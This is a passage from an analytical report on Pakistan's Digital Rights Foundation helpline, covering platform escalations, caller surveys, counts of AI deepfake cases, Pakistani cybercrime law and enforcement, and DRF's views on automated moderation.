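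YouTube answered fairly quickly but rejected a high proportion of requests. It usually replied that the content did not break its guidelines, even after DRF sent more context and pointed to violations of Pakistani law. Sarwar and colleagues maintain that the requests fit YouTube's policies. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the videos or YouTube's reasoning. None of the platforms appears to have responded publicly to DRF's escalation figures.

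Part of the disagreement may come from how moderators interpret local abuse. Baloch argues that harassment in Pakistan often relies on slang, coded language and religious or political insinuation, which human moderators and automated systems can miss. In 2022 and 2023 DRF reported a hate campaign against transgender people to Meta, which at first kept rejecting the requests. Meta's response improved slightly after several meetings with DRF.

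Twitter, now X, had cooperated well with the helpline, but its channel with the company broke down after May 2023, following internal changes there. The 2025 chart includes X again, so staff had found some way to reach it by then. DRF asks platforms to keep these channels stable, answer trusted partners faster and publish the outcomes of escalations by country. Baloch also wants platforms to limit the spread of disputed posts while they review credible complaints.

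### What callers told DRF

DRF also surveys some callers. All 39 respondents in 2025 were satisfied with the information they received, and 37 said the digital help had reduced the risk they faced. Fifteen pursued legal action and 18 did not. In 2023, 22 of 25 respondents reported a lower risk and 10 took legal action. Dawn reports that in another DRF survey, covering May 2024 to December 2025, 92% of respondents felt at less risk and 64% had received a first reply within minutes.

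DRF selected the people it surveyed, and they differ from its usual callers. Ten of the 39 people surveyed in 2025 were journalists, who made up about 3% of new cases. Only 15 had used the phone line, which receives 90% of cases. Sarwar and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and incomplete answers, but write that all 39 felt supported. When asked about emotional support during calls, 28 said yes, two said no and one said maybe. The rest had not used the phone or did not answer.

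These surveys are decent evidence that many callers value the advice, but much weaker evidence about whether the abuse stopped. DRF does not report what happened to the 15 people who took legal action. It acknowledges that "resolved" is hard to define, because pictures can resurface and some callers are content with a temporary fix.

No outside evaluation of the helpline appears to have been published. Baloch's study combines case records, surveys and interviews, but Baloch wrote it for DRF, and the helpline's manager was one of its reviewers.

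## Cases involving AI-made or altered images

In 2025 the helpline recorded 32 cases involving generative AI or deepfakes, about 1% of its new cases (calculated). Thirty came from women and trans women and two from men. The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) gives these images far more prominence in its publicity. The headline of a May 2026 DRF press release listed "deepfake abuse" among the major threats in Baloch's study, but the study has no separate count of deepfakes.

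### How DRF labels the cases

| Period | Label | All cases | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Non-consensual edited images | 35 | 33 |
| 2025 | Generative AI/deepfake | 32 | 30 |
| May 2024 to December 2025 | IBA, including edited images and deepfakes | not given | 514 |

The figures for women in the last two rows include trans women.

The 2023 label covers any edited picture, so it does not separate AI images from those made with older software such as Photoshop. It may also have missed some AI images, because non-consensual intimate images (NCII) had their own label, with 178 cases. In a press release about that year's cases, Digital Rights Foundation (2023) quoted Hyra Basit, the helpline's manager, on the use of "modern editing and generative AI" to produce NCII.

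The 2025 label includes the term AI, but the category overlaps with IBA, which had 361 cases that year. Sarwar and colleagues define IBA to include manipulated and edited images. If someone pasted a caller's face onto another body, staff could have recorded the case as IBA, as a deepfake or as both. Baloch's figure of 514 is broader still, because it also includes unaltered photographs that someone misused.

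There is only indirect evidence on AI cases in 2024. Digital Rights Foundation's *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2025), the press release on the 2024 report, mentions AI-generated images during elections. It says women accounted for 85% of NCII cases and 81% of IBA cases, but doesn't give the number of AI cases. Sarwar and colleagues write that AI cases fell in 2025, so there must have been at least 33 in 2024 if staff used the same label in both years.

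These figures don't show a trend. The 2023 and 2025 labels cover different things, and with numbers this small a few extra callers could turn a fall into a rise.

Dawn's *Rights*, a March 2024 feature, reported a much higher figure of 155 deepfake cases among 1,371 complaints to DRF in 2023. In the helpline's report for that year, 155 is the number of *NCII* cases from women, and 1,371 is the number of all cases affecting women. Dawn probably mislabelled the NCII cases as deepfakes, and the closest correct figure is the 33 cases of edited images.

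### Whether the harm is shrinking

Sarwar and colleagues warn against reading the 2025 drop in cases as good news. They suggest abusers may be targeting fewer private individuals with AI while AI images spread in posts about public events.

Three months before they published this, Dad told Dawn for its *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025) that the helpline had seen steadily more cases of deepfake pornography, doctored images, voice manipulation and AI impersonation, mostly against women in public life. She may have been describing a change over several years, and her list covers more than the AI label does. Neither she nor Sarwar and colleagues gave a figure for 2024, so it is hard to tell whether the two statements conflict.

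The helpline probably misses some AI cases. A woman who sees a fake nude picture of herself may not know whether someone made it with AI or by hand. A person who loses money to a cloned voice may never realise that the voice was fake, and staff would then record only fraud. Staff might also record a threat to make a deepfake as blackmail or sextortion.

Other victims never call. One woman told Dawn that in 2021 her boyfriend asked for nude pictures and she refused. Two days later he sent her fake ones, which he then spread online. She knew that legal helplines existed but was too afraid of her family's reaction to seek help.

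Undercounting could explain a fall only if staff missed a larger share of AI cases in 2025 than in 2024. That could have happened if fakes became harder to recognise, but DRF has offered no evidence that it did.

DRF's evidence that AI imagery is spreading is also limited. Its studies cover public posts about particular events and do not repeat the same search each year. These posts also differ from the helpline's caseload, because some depict people who could not contact it, such as an invented flood victim or a murdered child. AI content could therefore increase on TikTok while the helpline received fewer complaints about it.

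Outside figures are inconclusive. The FIA told Dawn that it received 1,180 complaints about deepfakes and NCII in 2023, and 1,020 in roughly the first ten weeks of 2024. That could fit a peak in 2024, but the FIA counted real and fake images together. Sarwar and colleagues also cite a UN Women study of women in public life worldwide, in which nearly one in four reported AI-assisted abuse. Such women are much more exposed to this abuse than the average caller, so the finding is compatible with a 1% share at the helpline.

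Some false sexual images are made without AI. Mona Alam, a television presenter, told Dawn that a campaign against her used a real, unedited video of another woman with Alam's name attached. The harm to her was much like that of a deepfake, but a count of AI cases would leave it out.

### What staff can do about a fake image

Staff first help the caller preserve evidence, such as screenshots and links, before the abuser can delete it. Basit told Dawn in 2024 that if a woman had no strong evidence, staff did not advise her to go to the FIA, because it could reject her case.

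The next step depends on where the image is. If it is spreading on social media, staff can escalate the case to the platform, as they do with real intimate images. For images on other websites, DRF has recommended StopNCII, a free service that turns a picture into a digital fingerprint called a hash. Participating companies compare the hash with images on their services and can block or remove copies. Pornography sites have separate removal procedures.

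Hash matching is useful against an abuser who keeps reposting the same fake, but much less so if the abuser keeps making new ones, since each new image needs its own hash. It also requires a copy of the picture, which a caller may not have if the abuser has only described it or threatened to make it. DRF does not publish how many callers have used StopNCII or whether it worked for them.

### What the law covers

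According to Dawn's summary, Section 21 of PECA makes it an offence to publicly display or send material that superimposes a person's face on a sexually explicit image. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of about five million rupees, or both. The maximum term rises to seven years if the victim is a minor.

Section 21 fits the typical pornographic deepfake well, but it is less clear whether it covers other fakes. Minahil Farooq, a lawyer who specialises in digital law, told Dawn that this depends on the deepfake's content. A woman from Karachi said a former boyfriend had doctored old pictures of the two of them hugging and sent them to her fiancé, who broke off the engagement. The originals contained no nudity, so Section 21 would apply only if he had made them sexually explicit. Otherwise she might have to rely on Section 20, which protects reputation.

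Usama Khilji, a digital rights activist, told Dawn that a threat to create a deepfake also does not clearly fall under any section of the law. Nasir's *Deepfakes and Digital Identity* considers what Pakistan could learn from Denmark's deepfake law.

Farieha Aziz, a co-founder of the digital rights group Bolo Bhi, puts more blame on enforcement. In Index on Censorship's *The journalists being threatened with artificial intelligence* (2024), she points out that PECA already covers morphed pictures and videos, but that complainants may hear nothing back or see their cases stall. The journalist Gharidah Farooqi told Index on Censorship that she had complained to the FIA eight times about online abuse. It acted quickly only on the last complaint, after someone published her home address and phone number.

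The FIA's figures support Aziz. Of the 1,180 complaints about deepfakes and NCII in 2023, only 12 led to a First Information Report, the document that opens a criminal case, and seven of those ended in conviction. New offences would do little for most complainants if so few complaints led to a criminal case.

The FIA blamed a lack of evidence and victims who settled with their abusers. DRF told Dawn that officers treated a case as settled if the man apologised in front of them and promised to stop. Many women accepted this because they mainly wanted the pictures gone.

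### What happened to callers' cases

DRF publishes no separate outcomes for AI cases. It does not separate fake images from real ones in its figures for referrals and escalations, and none of the four callers' accounts in the report for 2025 mentions AI.

The closest well-documented case began in 2021, when a woman from Daska, Punjab, contacted DRF. Someone had forwarded inappropriate images of her to WhatsApp groups and used a fake Facebook account to send them to her family. DRF took the case to the FIA, which arrested a suspect, and the courts refused him bail. Dawn presents this as a success but does not mention a verdict or say whether the images were real or altered.

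Another woman went to DRF and then the FIA about a stranger who was using her photographs on fake profiles. The profiles disappeared and the messages stopped. She told Dawn that she had tried several things at once and did not know which one had worked. These cases show that callers can get relief from image abuse, but they offer little evidence of how well the helpline handles synthetic images.

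### AI content about public events

DRF has found much more AI content in public posts than in callers' complaints. Basit and colleagues write that deepfake images and videos of women politicians and journalists spread around the time of the February 2024 general election. Dawn's account of the helpline's 2024 report describes a surge of such material, meant to humiliate the women and discredit their work. Neither account gives the number of posts or explains how DRF found them.

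Index on Censorship reports that 36 journalists, 22 women and 14 men, contacted DRF between January and November 2023, in the months before the election. The complaints it lists range from blasphemy accusations to threats of violence, and none is specifically about AI images. Many of the election deepfakes may have appeared later, or their targets may have sought help elsewhere.

Deepfakes also targeted powerful women. Arab News' *Deepfakes weaponized to target Pakistan's women leaders* (2024) describes a sexualised deepfake of Azma Bokhari, Punjab's information minister. A year later, she told Dawn that the video had not achieved what its makers wanted, and that nothing would change until a court punished at least one perpetrator as a test case.

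In 2025 DRF monitored social media during the conflict between India and Pakistan. Sarwar and colleagues report that low-quality AI content and aggressively masculine messages spread widely on platforms, and that abuse targeted women and gender minorities on both sides of the border. During the floods that September, DRF found AI-made pictures and videos that were used for political propaganda and threatened to disrupt relief work. Some showed sexualised women as distressed flood victims. Sarwar and colleagues give no sample sizes for this monitoring, so their summary identifies kinds of abuse but doesn't show how common they were.

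For the Digital Rights Foundation's 2026 study *Violation Even After Death*, Maria Nazar and Sara Imran examined more than 60 posts and comments on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram about the rape and murder of a seven-year-old girl in the city of Sargodha that June. They found more than 20 TikTok accounts devoted to the case, which posted at least four or five AI videos a day, apparently per account. Some accounts had switched from other AI content, and others were new.

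The videos used the likenesses of the girl and the alleged killer. Many dramatised the crime or invited sympathy for him. Nazar and Imran argue that people made this material for attention, money or sexual gratification. They also describe deepfakes from 2025 in which Sana Yousaf, a murdered teenage content creator, appeared to absolve the suspect in her killing.

The study shows how quickly a few accounts can fill a platform with AI content of this kind when reliable information about a crime is scarce, though sixty posts about one murder are too few to show how much of it exists in Pakistan. The study also reveals a gap in the helpline's model, which depends on a victim or someone close to her asking for help. When the victim is dead and dozens of strangers are posting, the platform has to act without waiting for her family to complain.

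### Automated moderation and AI in the helpline

DRF doubts that platforms' automated systems can review content well in Pakistan. Basit and colleagues complained in the report for 2023 that automated review under a single global policy removes either too much or too little, especially in languages other than English. Two years later Sarwar and colleagues made the same criticism and asked platforms to train their systems on more regional languages, images and local forms of threat.

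Baloch sees context as the main problem, so better language data may not be enough. In *Violation Even After Death*, the Digital Rights Foundation asks for moderation in regional languages and attention to cultural nuance.

Dad went further in April 2025, saying that cultural nuance and lived experience "cannot be programmed" and warning companies against using automation to cut costs. DRF's experience of rejected reports supports the complaint that platforms make poor decisions, but it doesn't show that AI could never make good ones. DRF has not published a test of any moderation system, and newer models may handle context better than those DRF was criticising.

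By March 2026 Dad was also interested in using AI within the helpline, and in her introduction to Sarwar and colleagues' report she suggested it could help detect threats earlier and improve support for callers, provided DRF used it responsibly. She did not name a tool or describe a trial. AI might help the helpline's small team, for example by giving basic safety advice at night, when no staff are on duty. It would also create new risks, since callers send the helpline intimate pictures and details that could endanger them if leaked. DRF has not yet explained which tasks it would give to AI or how it would protect that material.
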